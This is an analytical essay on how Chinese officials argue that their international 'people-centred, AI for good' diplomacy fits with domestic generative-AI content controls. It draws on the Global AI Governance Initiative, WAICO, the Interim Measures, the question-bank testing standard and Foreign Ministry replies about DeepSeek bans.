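# How Chinese officials defend "people-centred, AI for good" diplomacy as consistent with domestic regulation

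## What has China promised abroad, and what does it require of AI at home?

Since October 2023 the Chinese government has promoted its own approach to governing artificial intelligence (AI) under two slogans. "People-centred" (以人为本) means that AI should serve human wellbeing, and "AI for good" (智能向善) means that countries should develop it for beneficial ends. Chinese leaders have used these ideas as the basis for a statement of principles, an action plan and an international organisation in Shanghai. At home, companies that offer generative AI to the public must uphold the Communist Party's official values and keep forbidden political content out of their products. Critics object that China promotes people-centred AI abroad while censoring and monitoring its own citizens. Chinese officials say the two policies are consistent.

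Two institutions handle most of China's AI diplomacy and domestic regulation. The Foreign Ministry publishes the diplomatic texts, explains them to reporters and negotiates with other governments. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content and takes the lead on generative AI, which produces text, images or sound on request. The CAC also serves as the office of a Communist Party commission on cyberspace, so it answers to the party as well as to the government.

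### The promises abroad

Xi Jinping, China's president and party leader, announced the Global AI Governance Initiative (the Initiative) in Beijing on 18 October 2023, at the opening of the third Belt and Road Forum. The forum is a summit for countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme, most of them developing countries. The day before the announcement, the United States had tightened its export controls on advanced AI chips. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs presented the Initiative as part of Xi's wider programmes for global development, security and civilisation.

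The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) makes suggestions to other governments and binds no one, including China. It says countries should take a people-centred approach to increase "the wellbeing of humanity", "on the premise of ensuring social security" and respecting humanity's rights and interests. "Social security" here translates 社会安全, which means the safety of society, not pensions. AI for good means respecting international law and aligning AI with "humanity's common values", which China lists as peace, development, equity, justice, democracy and freedom.

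China says that anyone who supplies AI products to another country should respect its sovereignty and "strictly abide by" its laws. China also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or intervene in other countries' internal affairs, social systems and social order.

China also says all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system", wording that puts one-party states on the same footing as liberal democracies. It opposes "drawing ideological lines", exclusive groups and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain.

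Other clauses would look familiar in a Western statement of AI ethics. Under them, governments and developers should protect personal privacy and data security, and avoid bias on grounds of ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender. They should keep AI under human control, test systems according to their level of risk, and set up ethical review. China also supports United Nations talks on an international institution to govern AI. When the spokesperson listed the Initiative's core components on 18 October, the list covered the two slogans, equal rights to development, risk testing, broad consensus on rules, and help for poorer countries, but not privacy or non-discrimination.

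That last item became the main business of 2024, when China sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on helping countries build AI capacity and issued a capacity-building plan "for Good and for All". The next general statement came on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference, an annual gathering of companies and officials in Shanghai. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) (the Action Plan) rests on six principles:

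- AI for good, at the service of humanity
- respect for national sovereignty
- support for development goals
- AI that is safe and controllable
- fair and inclusive access
- openness to cooperation

The Initiative treated sovereignty as a rule for how suppliers should behave in foreign markets. The Action Plan raises it to a founding principle, the second on its list.

Thirteen points follow, most of them about infrastructure, open-source software, energy and industry. Four bear on how a state treats its own people:

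- **Point 6, on data.** Countries should promote the "lawful, orderly and free flow of data" while safeguarding privacy, and should make training data more diverse in order to eliminate discrimination.
- **Point 9, on the public sector.** Public bodies should become "leaders and pacesetters" in using AI, with healthcare, education and transport as the examples. They should assess the safety of their systems regularly and strictly enforce data and privacy protection. Policing does not come up.
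- **Point 10, on safety.** Governments should assess risks, manage AI by category and tier, and explore ways of tracing AI services to prevent misuse.
- **Point 11, on the UN.** Countries should treat the UN as the "main channel" and build a global digital system that complies with international law and respects national sovereignty and "developmental differences".

The phrase "human rights" appears in neither the Initiative nor the Action Plan, although both refer to "rights and interests".

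On the day of the Action Plan's release, Premier Li Qiang proposed the body that became the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). According to CGTN's *Premier Li Qiang* (2025), a report by China's state broadcaster, he called for AI to become an international public good and remain a tool under human control. He also offered to share Chinese experience and products, especially with the Global South. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported that he justified the new body by arguing that global AI governance had become fragmented and needed common rules. According to Pandaily's *China Proposes "World AI Cooperation Organization" at WAIC 2025*, Beijing wanted a "useful supplement" to the UN in which each member could develop AI according to its own circumstances.

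Xi himself raised the proposal with leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum in South Korea on 1 November 2025. He said in *Jointly Forging a Sustainable and Brighter Future* (Xi, 2025) that AI should serve "the well-being of people of all countries and regions". He hoped the organisation would supply public goods through cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technological standards.

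Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with Foreign Minister Wang Yi signing for China. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and "adheres to the people-centered principle". UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. The next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of the Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

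Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. This brought the total to 37. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European standardisation project in China, lists 16 members under Asia (including Russia), 13 under Africa, five under Latin America and the Caribbean and three under Europe. The members include Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but none belongs to the European Union or the G7.

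The law professor Magliveras (2026) summarises the agreement's main articles. Under Article 2, members aim to develop AI with a "human-centric approach", widen access to it, create a non-discriminatory environment for its development, and address its risks together. Article 3 limits the organisation to civilian AI and tasks it with aligning members' strategies, governance rules and technical standards. A council of all members decides by consensus if possible, and otherwise by a two-thirds majority. The agreement takes effect once three states ratify it. Any state may apply to join, and Article 10 sets no criteria, so a government's treatment of its own citizens is not a formal condition of entry.

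SESEC reports that WAICO's principles include respect for "national sovereignty and civilizational diversity". Neither Magliveras nor SESEC mentions a human-rights clause, but both summarise selectively, so the preamble or an article they leave out could still refer to human rights.

Xi gave the fullest recent statement of the diplomatic position on 17 July 2026, the day after the signing. Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, urged all countries to "take a people-centered approach and develop AI for the positive and for good". He then made four arguments:

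- Countries should share technology openly, so that all sectors benefit.
- They should keep AI secure and under human control through law, monitoring and early warning, and should together oppose "overstretching the national security concept", a standard Chinese complaint about foreign restrictions.
- AI should not erode the diversity of civilisations, and humanity's common values should shape the values of AI.
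- Governments should agree on a global framework, with an important role for the UN, and help poorer countries catch up.

Xi then offered 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, cooperation centres with six regional groupings including the African Union, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. He did not use the word "sovereignty", although China put forward a principle of "digital sovereignty" at the UN that same month. In the same speech, he presented China's domestic regulation as a credential, saying the country was "continuously improving laws, regulations, policies, mechanisms" to keep AI safe, secure and controllable.

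### The rules at home

Those laws and regulations began before the Initiative. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Sheehan (2023) examined the first three sets of rules, which covered recommendation algorithms (2021), synthetic media such as deepfakes (2022) and generative AI (a draft of April 2023). He found that the CAC clearly led the other agencies and that information control was "a central goal of all three measures". He also warned foreign readers against focusing only on information control, because the same rules contain real protections for workers and consumers.

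Sheehan traces China's rules on recommendation algorithms to a Communist Party backlash in 2017 against ByteDance's news apps, whose algorithms decided what each user saw. The party considered this a threat to its power to set the public agenda. The rules therefore require providers to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and to manually adjust lists of trending topics so that they reflect government priorities.

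While officials were drafting the rules, journalists and academics exposed the dangerous schedules that algorithms set for food-delivery riders, and the drafters added protections for such workers. They also barred excessive price discrimination. The rules gave users the right to switch off recommendations, delete the tags that platforms use to profile them, and get an explanation when an algorithm has a major effect on their interests.

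The same regulation created the algorithm registry, which the CAC has used ever since. Developers must register any algorithm with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", meaning that it could influence what people think or help them to organise. They must disclose the data they trained it on and complete a security self-assessment, and the authorities then publish a shortened version of the filing. This disclosure can expose a defective product, but whether a developer must register depends on the algorithm's potential political influence, not its danger to users.

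The synthetic-media rules that followed in November 2022 also combine political controls with protections for the public. Content must "adhere to the correct political direction" and not disturb economic and social order. Providers must label synthetic content that might mislead the public, and prompt users to get consent from anyone whose personal information they edit. Users must register under their real names, which helps investigators trace both fraudsters and dissidents.

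ChatGPT appeared five days after the CAC and its partner agencies had finished those rules, and the CAC began drafting new ones. Its April 2023 draft would have required both training data and output to be "true and accurate", a standard that Sheehan thought chatbots might be unable to meet. The final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, was much less restrictive. It requires providers to take effective steps to improve accuracy rather than guarantee it. The measures took effect on 15 August 2023, two months before Xi announced the Initiative.

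The political requirements survived the softening. Article 4 of the Interim Measures obliges providers and users to uphold the core socialist values, the party's official list of twelve, which runs from prosperity and democracy to patriotism and friendship. (Democracy, freedom and justice are on this list and also among the "common values" in the Initiative.) The article goes on to ban several kinds of content:

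- incitement to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system
- material that endangers national security or harms the country's image
- incitement to separatism, or material that undermines national unity and social stability
- terrorism, extremism and ethnic hatred
- violence, obscenity, and false and harmful information

Most governments restrict some of what is on that list, such as terrorist propaganda, but the bans on harming the national image and undermining social stability reach much further into ordinary political speech. To protect users, the Interim Measures also require providers to guard against discrimination, respect privacy and intellectual property, collect no unnecessary personal information, and take steps to keep minors from becoming dependent on their services. Under Article 17, services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people need a security assessment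 and an entry in the algorithm registry. These rules apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a company that builds a model without offering it to that public.

"Core socialist values" is too vague a phrase for an engineer to test, so China's national cybersecurity standards committee supplied a procedure in February 2024, in its *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. The committee listed 31 risks in five groups. Violations of core socialist values come first, followed by discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliability in sensitive uses such as medical advice. A provider then tests its model with three banks of questions:

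| Question bank | Minimum size | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| General questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | Give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a random sample |
| Questions it should decline, on political values and discrimination | 500 | Refuse at least 95% of a random sample |
| Questions it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups | 500 | Refuse no more than 5% of a random sample |

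Inspectors also read at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, and 96% must be acceptable. The third question bank prevents a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse every question about politics. The chatbot has to discuss the Chinese political system, and its answers have to be acceptable. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced the 2024 document on 1 November 2025 and kept the question-bank method.

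Labelling became a general duty on 1 September 2025, under measures that the CAC issued with three other agencies. Providers must put a visible or audible label on AI-generated content that could mislead people, and must also add a hidden label to the file's metadata. Online platforms must check for the hidden labels and warn users about content that appears to be synthetic. These rules mainly protect consumers, and the European Union has adopted similar ones. The metadata also identify the service that produced a file, which makes unwelcome content easier to trace.

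By 2026 regulators had moved on to systems that act for people or keep them company. *China's new AI rules*, a lawyer's analysis by Zhao, covers new rules on AI ethics, AI agents and human-like AI. Zhao says they share the principle that AI should assist people and should not "harm, deceive or exploit them". Zhao links the rules on human-like AI, which cover companion chatbots and digital avatars, to fears of emotional dependence, manipulation and psychological harm, above all among minors and older adults. Zhao distinguishes these dangers to users from the concern with content that dominated the earlier rules.

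On 8 May 2026, the CAC and two economic ministries published a policy document on AI agents, which are systems that plan a task and carry it out with little supervision. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* provides a translation. Users keep the right to know what an agent is doing and the final say over its decisions, and an agent may not go beyond what its user has authorised. In sensitive sectors, regulators will decide where companies may use agents and can require filing, testing and product recalls. The ministries also want agents widely used in government services, the courts and public security, and Geopolitechs lists "public opinion guidance" among the applications.

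In the agents document, the CAC also applies the diplomatic slogans to China itself. The security section opens by calling for a "people-centered and AI-for-good approach". In its first measure, the three agencies call for professional institutions to use their content resources and review mechanisms to keep agents in line with the law and with "mainstream societal values".

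## How do officials argue that the two fit together?

Chinese officials have made their case in pieces, in UN papers, press briefings and speeches since 2017. Put together, it has four premises:

1. Each state may choose how to govern the internet on its territory, and may regulate content there. China claimed this right in *China's Views on the Application of the Principle of Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, a paper of December 2021.
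2. Freedom online needs order, and governments may control information to protect their citizens. Wang Jianchao, a CAC official, paired freedom with order at a briefing in 2017. The Foreign Ministry added the point about protecting citizens in *China's Positions on Global Digital Governance* (2023).
3. A people-centred policy improves wellbeing, promotes development and keeps society safe, in ways that suit national conditions. This combines the Initiative with the same 2023 paper.
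4. Each state's right to choose its own path covers AI. The Foreign Ministry told the UN so in *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), and its spokespeople Lin Jian and Guo Jiakun have repeated it.

If all four premises hold, China can control the output of AI services at home, ask countries in its diplomacy to respect one another's rules, and call both policies people-centred. Officials state the premises, sometimes in looser terms, but the conclusion in this form is inferred from them.

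Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, has come close to saying that China's AI diplomacy is consistent with its domestic regulation. In a speech at a UN event in Xi'an in August (*Remarks by Sun Xiaobo, Coordinator for Artificial Intelligence Affairs*, 2026), Sun cited the Interim Measures, China's main rules on generative AI, as part of China's effort to keep AI "safe, reliable, and controllable". Moments later, Sun called for AI to respect every country's sovereignty. Sun did not mention that the Interim Measures require AI services to uphold core socialist values, the requirement that most needs defending.

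### Sovereignty as one rule for every state

China's 2021 paper is the legal foundation of the case. It followed a broader Chinese statement on rules for cyberspace from October of that year, according to CCDCOE's *National position of the People's Republic of China (2021)*, an entry in a legal reference work by a NATO-accredited research centre. China defines sovereignty in cyberspace as a state's "internal supremacy and external independence" over the infrastructure, organisations, activities, data and information on its territory. It derives four rights from this:

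- **Independence.** A state chooses its own path of development and its own model of internet governance, free from outside interference.
- **Equality.** It takes part in writing international rules on the same footing as every other state.
- **Jurisdiction.** It may make laws on online activity, administer them, and judge cases under them. It may also act against some activity abroad that has a "genuine and substantial connection" to it.
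- **Defence.** It may build up its security and take lawful measures against infringement from outside.

China explicitly says that the right to regulate, which comes from jurisdiction, extends to content. In its view, states may "restrict the dissemination of information that infringes upon public interests", provided they follow national and international law. They may also stop overseas organisations from spreading distorted facts that seriously damage national security and public interests. China does not define "public interests", so in practice each government decides what they are.

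If every state has the right to regulate, China may keep separatist content out of its chatbots, and Brazil may set different rules for its own. A Chinese company that sells AI in Brazil must obey Brazilian law, as the Initiative demands of all suppliers, and a foreign company in China must obey Chinese law. On this argument, domestic content control and respect for other countries' rules both follow from the same principle. China does not draw this conclusion in the 2021 paper, but the paper contains every step of the argument, including a commitment to oppose "the practice of double standards".

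The appeal to sovereignty is a good answer to the simplest charge of hypocrisy. The Initiative doesn't promise the world uncensored AI, so censoring AI at home doesn't contradict it. But sovereignty only establishes who may decide. It can't show that a decision is good for the people who live under it, which is what "people-centred" claims.

The 2021 paper attaches duties to the rights, and the most specific ones protect other states. No state may break into another's networks, spy on it through "mass surveillance", support separatists there, or knowingly let attackers operate from its territory. The duties to a state's own population are looser. Governments must protect "lawful rights and interests", which are largely the rights their own laws grant, and must promote openness and freedom "while ensuring order, security and development". China also says that states should follow universally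 recognised principles of international law when they exercise sovereignty. It names non-intervention as one of these but doesn't mention human rights.

### Order as a condition of freedom

Officials appeal to order to argue that content control benefits citizens. *Sovereignty, free flow seen as cyber keys* (Wang Qingyun, 2017, China Daily) reports that two did so at a briefing in Beijing on 2 March 2017, the day after China issued its first international strategy on cyberspace. Long Zhou, the Foreign Ministry's coordinator for cyber affairs, argued that sovereignty does not conflict with the free flow of information, and that effective governance has to pursue that free flow while also protecting China's public security and interests. Wang Jianchao, a deputy head of the CAC's international bureau, said that cyberspace, like the real world, needs "not only the advocacy of freedom, but also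 the assurance of order".

Long's examples of what sovereign governments do online were protecting key infrastructure and fighting cybercrime. Hardly anyone objects to either, but neither is a reason for a chatbot to refuse a question about political values. Wang Jianchao's remark that cyberspace needs both freedom and order is also weaker than the defence requires, because it gives neither automatic priority when they conflict, whereas China's content rules put order first. The 2021 paper's phrase, freedom "while ensuring order", comes closer to that ranking.

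The Foreign Ministry made this argument most fully in May 2023, in *China's Positions on Global Digital Governance*. It wrote that states should respect their citizens' "rights and fundamental freedoms" online and "in the meantime" may manage and regulate the transmission of information. They may do so to stop violations of citizens' own rights, or to stop unlawful acts that endanger public order or national security, or incite violence and discrimination. The ministry thus presents censorship as partly a protection for the citizens whose reading it limits.

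This argument has some merit. Threats and ethnic incitement drive people out of public debate, and false rumours can get people killed, so a government that removes them may leave its citizens freer. But the ministry's list goes further. It said all states should also prevent people from publishing material that incites subversion or secession, "jeopardizes state unity", or spreads rumours that disturb the economic and social order. These items closely resemble the bans in Article 4 of the Interim Measures, which took effect less than three months later. The ministry left out the two most distinctively Chinese items in Article 4, the duty to uphold core socialist values and the ban on harming the country's image.

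So by 2023 China was recommending a trimmed version of its rules to every country, as well as asking other governments to tolerate the rules themselves. That makes its foreign and domestic policies more consistent than the sovereignty argument alone would, since the two now share some content as well as a procedure. It also makes the defence harder to present as neutral between national approaches, because a country that rejects the list is turning down China's advice about what order requires as well as choosing a different path.

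### What does "people-centred" mean?

Both arguments lead back to the slogan. The Chinese text of the Initiative (*全球人工智能治理倡议*), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, refers to the wellbeing and "rights and interests" of humankind (人类) rather than of the individual person.

The Foreign Ministry explains more of the thinking in its 2023 paper, which paired "people-centered" with "AI for good" five months before the Initiative. It calls development "the primary and basic human right". Under the heading of human rights online, it first calls on states to spread the benefits of digital technology and oppose sanctions that hold other countries back. It also warns governments against interfering in one another's affairs "under the excuse of protecting online human rights". On AI, it wants each country to set up ethical review suited to its "national conditions", taking account of its stage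 of development and its social and cultural characteristics.

Someone who starts from individual rights would read "people-centred" quite differently. They would call a policy people-centred if it upheld people's claims against their own government, such as the freedom to criticise it and to keep their private lives from it, even when officials found those claims inconvenient. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu 2026), a Carnegie Endowment essay, judges China by this standard and concludes that the country approaches AI governance as a way of "entrenching state control, rather than safeguarding individual liberties".

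The best case for the official reading starts with people who have no access to AI. A farmer without a reliable connection may benefit far more from a storm warning than from the right to an uncensored chatbot. Poorer countries need data centres and trained engineers, which individual freedoms alone don't provide, and the governments that talk most about those freedoms have sometimes restricted the technology these countries want. Many harms from AI also fall on whole groups, as when synthetic videos set one community against another, and individual lawsuits are a slow remedy. Under the official reading, a government may act early and adapt its response to a society it knows better than outsiders do.

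The case for the individual reading is that governments often don't know what their people need until somebody is free to tell them. China's protections for food-delivery riders, for example, followed exposure by journalists and academics. A ban on reporting that "disturbs social order" could have suppressed that story, leaving the riders worse off even by the official measure of wellbeing. And if the government both defines wellbeing, safety and national conditions and restricts the speech of those who disagree, it becomes very hard for any of its policies to fall short of those standards.

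The official and individual readings overlap more than the rhetoric suggests. China lists freedom and democracy among humanity's common values, and the 2023 paper calls on states to protect personal privacy. A defender of individual rights can accept that a hungry or frightened population is not free in any useful sense. The readings conflict when a citizen says something true that the authorities consider destabilising. The Chinese texts put development and social safety first and give the citizen no independent way to contest the result. The individual reading therefore seems the better test of a government's conduct at home, though the official reading fairly describes much of what China offers abroad.

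### The extension to AI in 2026

Officials first developed these arguments for the internet. Within one week in July 2026, they restated them for AI, variously in terms of governance models, culture, and digital sovereignty.

On 17 July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the CAC proposed a non-binding Global Cooperation Initiative on Mutual Trust, Interconnection and Interoperability of Intelligent Agents, as CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* translates the title. Most of its ten sections concern engineering, such as ways for agents from different countries to identify themselves and exchange information. In the seventh section, according to the full text in Yicai's *《智能体互信互联互操作全球合作倡议》发布* (2026), the CAC asks countries to respect differences between their systems of data security and personal data protection. In the ninth, it calls for respect for different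 countries' "governance models and value choices" (治理模式与价值选择) and for avoiding "one-way export" (单向输出).

The censorship agency that requires Chinese chatbots to uphold core socialist values now uses the sovereignty argument to ask foreign governments to treat such requirements as a national choice. The warning against one-way export also applies to China, at least on paper, since Chinese companies sell models with values built into them too.

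Xi spoke at the same conference that day in terms of culture, and the word for sovereignty, 主权, does not appear in the Chinese text of his speech. But three days later *鼓励包容并蓄 促进文明互鉴* (Feng, Xing and Tang, 2026), a commentary for the state news agency Xinhua, connected his remarks on cultural diversity to WAICO's principle of respect for sovereignty. In August Sun quoted Xi on understanding between civilisations and immediately added that AI "must fully respect the sovereignty of all countries".

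The Xinhua commentary also offers a reason why sovereignty should matter more for AI than for earlier technology. Feng and colleagues argue that AI carries values because cultural preferences enter at every stage of its development and use. If so, a government that leaves AI's values alone gets a system with its builder's values, very often those of an American company, not a neutral one. This is probably the best new argument on the official side, and governments with no sympathy for the Communist Party could accept it.

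However, it doesn't fully connect culture to sovereignty. A culture belongs to a whole population, including dissidents, minorities and people who find the official version of their traditions absurd, while sovereignty, as China defines it, belongs to the state. "AI should respect Chinese culture" leads to "AI should follow the Chinese government's rules" only if one assumes that the government speaks for the culture. Neither Sun nor the Xinhua writers defend that assumption.

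The Foreign Ministry introduced the principle of digital sovereignty a few days after the conference. Its delegation submitted the new position paper to a UN cybersecurity body that held its first plenary meeting in New York from 20 to 24 July, according to *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026), a ministry notice. Lin Jian called digital sovereignty "another important principle after cyber sovereignty" in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on China Releasing the Position Paper* (2026).

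Cyber sovereignty is mainly about a government's authority over what happens on its territory, while digital sovereignty, as the ministry defines it in the position paper, lets countries choose their own path of AI development and their own "AI technologies, products, and services". The ministry adds that no country "should be forced to take sides". This protects a government that wants to buy Chinese AI against American pressure not to. The ministry says nothing in the paper about censoring chatbots, and uses neither "people-centred" nor "AI for good". It comes closest to discussing domestic regulation when it calls for governments to lead internet governance and warns that private companies should not replace them. The new principle would nonetheless cover China's content rules, because it includes a right to choose one's own path.

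Guo Jiakun went further than the position paper on 26 October. According to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on October 26, 2026*, he said that every country has a right "to possess the foundational capabilities for independent AI development" and to seek a path suited to its national conditions. This extends the paper's claim of a freedom to choose into a right to the capabilities needed to exercise it, which suits an audience of countries that have little AI of their own. He ended the same answer by promising to promote AI "for good and for all", linking the slogan to the sovereignty argument.

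The state broadcaster CCTV asked Lin about the position paper and Guo about help for developing countries. Their answers show how the ministry likes to frame its principles, but neither spokesman had to explain how those principles fit with censorship.

### Why broad principles suit the defence

Researchers outside China have noted that much of the case depends on undefined terms. In *Framing AI at the UN*, Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło (2026) collected 794 Chinese-language documents containing speeches by China's diplomats at the UN in 2024 and 2025, and coded each passage by theme. When AI appeared alongside another theme, that theme was development in 40% of cases, governance in 29% and security in 13%. They concluded that the central feature of China's language on AI was deliberate "normative ambiguity". Words such as "fairness" and "people-centred" attract a broad coalition, limit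 outside scrutiny and leave room for each government's domestic policy.

The figures support the emphasis on development better than the claim about motive, because vague wording is common in UN diplomacy, where texts often need the agreement of governments with different views. Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło also report that China's diplomats avoid discussing surveillance and algorithmic control at home. Their coding scheme had no category for surveillance or rights, so this finding rests on their reading of the speeches, not on the counts. Still, the effect they describe does not depend on intent, because a principle that never specifies what a government owes its critics cannot be used to show that the government has failed to provide it.

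Basu stresses the audience for this argument. Controls on online information have spread well beyond authoritarian states, and Basu names India and Indonesia as democracies that have used internet shutdowns, blocking or surveillance. Such governments have their own reasons to welcome a strong right to regulate. In May 2026, however, Basu doubted that developing countries would adopt China's vision wholesale, since many of them also value human-rights safeguards, and noted that they had not backed China's proposed institutions. The WAICO signings two months later made the point about institutions out of date. They don't settle whether developing countries will adopt the whole vision, because a country can join for the training and technology without accepting China's view of censorship.

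Johanna Costigan, an editor at Stanford's DigiChina project, makes a similar point about audience in DigiChina's *Forum* on the July conference. Officials in Washington may dismiss Xi's lines on cultural diversity, but most countries have no leading AI company and may find an offer of respect and inclusion attractive. Costigan doubts that China would honour the offer when doing so conflicted with its political preferences, and uses Taiwan as a test. Developers there are building a language model on Taiwanese government data, the languages of the island's ethnic minorities and traditional Chinese characters, partly to reduce dependence on Chinese models. The project fits the wording of the CAC's initiative well because it aims to protect a distinct culture from one-way export. But Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China, so under its own doctrine the right to choose belongs to Beijing.

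## How have officials answered particular criticisms?

Foreign reporters had a good opportunity to question Chinese officials about AI in early 2025, when governments began to restrict DeepSeek. The Hangzhou start-up had just released a model about as capable as OpenAI's at a fraction of the cost. Italy banned its app nationwide over privacy, while Taiwan, Australia and four American states banned it only on government devices, according to GZERO Media's *South Korea halts downloads of DeepSeek*. South Korea also blocked it on official devices on 6 February, as Lim (2025) reported in *South Korea's government is the latest to block China's DeepSeek*.

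### The standard reply on DeepSeek

That day the South Korean news agency Yonhap asked the Foreign Ministry how China saw the bans. The ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on February 6, 2025*, records an answer in three parts:

- The Chinese government takes data privacy and security seriously and protects them "in accordance with the law".
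- It has never asked anyone to "collect or store data against laws", Guo said, and never will.
- China opposes moves to "overstretch the concept of national security or politicize trade and tech issues".

Guo added that China would protect the lawful rights of its companies. He denied something specific only in the second part of his answer. The first part is a general assurance about Chinese law, and the third concerns the motives of the governments imposing the bans. Guo did not say what DeepSeek collects, where it keeps the data or who can see them, but Yonhap had asked only how China viewed the bans, which invited a general comment.

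Four days later China Daily, a state newspaper, asked Guo about DeepSeek's success. According to the ministry's *Regular Press Conference on February 10, 2025*, he praised open-source AI that every country could use, promised to govern AI "for good and for all", and said China was against "drawing lines along ideological difference". The question had not mentioned ideology or any foreign ban. At the same briefing Bloomberg asked about a report that Beijing was listing American technology firms to target with antitrust investigations, as leverage in trade talks. Guo said he was not familiar with it, then repeated that China opposes overstretching national security, although the question was about pressure that China itself might be putting on foreign companies.

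South Korea's privacy regulator then suspended new downloads of DeepSeek from 15 February because the app did not comply with the country's Personal Information Protection Act, according to *韩国应用商店下架Deepseek* (2025), a report by the Chinese service of the German broadcaster DW. Existing users could keep using the app, and the regulator said it would allow downloads again once DeepSeek had made the necessary changes. DeepSeek admitted that it had not paid enough attention to South Korean law when it launched abroad, and promised to cooperate.

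When the French agency AFP asked about the suspension, Guo referred the details to the "competent authorities". In the ministry's *Regular Press Conference on February 17, 2025*, he said that China asks its companies to "strictly abide by local laws and regulations" overseas, and that he hoped "relevant countries" would not broaden the concept of national security or politicise trade and technology. The first half of this answer applies the Initiative's rule for suppliers to a real case, and comes closer than any of the other replies to accepting that a foreign regulator's concerns might be valid.

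Lou Qinjian, spokesperson for the annual session of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, gave a broader answer on 4 March when asked about DeepSeek's popularity and concerns over AI. According to CGTN's *NPC spokesperson explains how China ensures data privacy, security* (2025), Lou repeated the assurance about legal protection and the objection to overstretching national security. He added that China had proposed the Initiative to stop innovation becoming a game for rich countries and rich people. This linked the defence of a Chinese company to the official idea of wellbeing, since cheap AI helps people who could not afford the alternative. The argument does not resolve the privacy concern, because a cheap service can still misuse its users' data. Lou spoke for the body that passes China's data laws, but CGTN's account names no particular law.

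The allegation became more specific in April, when South Korea's data protection authority said that DeepSeek had transferred user information and prompts without permission while the app was still available for download, according to *Chinese FM responds to S.Korea's claim that DeepSeek transfers user data abroad* (Global Times, 2025). Reuters asked Guo about this the same day, and he replied that he was "not familiar with the exact situation". He then repeated the three-part answer, according to the ministry's *Regular Press Conference on April 24, 2025*. He neither confirmed nor denied the transfers.

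The ministry's English wording changed slightly between February and April. In February Guo denied asking anyone to collect or store data "against laws". In April he denied asking anyone to do so "for the Chinese government against laws", which is a narrower denial. The extra words may be a translator's choice, because Global Times, a party-run newspaper, translated the April remark without any reference to collecting data for the government. It would therefore be unwise to infer a change of policy from them.

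### What does the denial rule out?

Guo's denial covers only illegal requests for data, but foreign governments also worry about legal ones. If Chinese law allowed a security agency to order DeepSeek to hand over a user's prompts, the order would not be "against laws", and Guo's denial would still be true. How much the denial should reassure those governments depends on what Chinese law allows, which Guo didn't describe.

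He also did not say which country's law he meant. Sending a South Korean user's prompts abroad without consent might break South Korean law without breaking Chinese law. In February, Guo said that companies must obey local rules, which implies that South Korean law applies to DeepSeek in South Korea. But he was describing what China asks of its companies, and the regulator was alleging that DeepSeek had failed to obey those rules.

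Guo denied that the government asks companies to "collect or store" data illegally, but the denial doesn't mention government access to data that companies already hold. A chatbot company collects prompts to run its service, so a government that wanted them would only need access.

These exchanges raise a concern about what the Chinese state could do. They don't show that officials have read anyone's DeepSeek prompts, and the reporters offered no evidence that they had. Officials could address the concern by explaining which agencies may demand data from an AI company, whether those powers cover users abroad, and whether the company can refuse or appeal. They could also argue that other governments have similar powers over their own technology companies, which is partly true, but they would have to set out China's powers first to make that comparison.

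### Censorship and surveillance

Chinese officials can respond more easily to criticism about data protection than about political control, because they can say that they share the goal of protecting data. Questions about political control are central to the charge that "people-centred" diplomacy is inconsistent with domestic policy.

On 12 February 2025, AFP asked for China's response to remarks by JD Vance, the American vice-president, and to the United States' refusal to sign the joint statement of an AI summit in Paris. Vance had told the summit that "authoritarian regimes" were using AI to control their citizens and were subsidising cheap technology for export. According to the ministry's *Regular Press Conference on February 12, 2025*, Guo repeated much of his answer to China Daily from two days before, almost word for word. He said China takes AI safety seriously, supports inclusive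 AI, helps developing countries, and opposes ideological lines and the overstretching of national security. He said nothing about the control of citizens, subsidies or the American refusal to sign. One question earlier, he had told CCTV that China wanted the world to promote "AI for good".

The Chinese embassy in Washington came somewhat closer to an answer in July. The Standard's *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows* recounts that Reuters had seen an American government memo on tests of Chinese models, including DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3. State and Commerce Department officials gave the models standard lists of questions in Chinese and English, then scored whether each model engaged with a question and how closely its answer followed Beijing's position. The Chinese models' answers were much more likely than the American models' to support Beijing's position,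 for example on disputed islands in the South China Sea.

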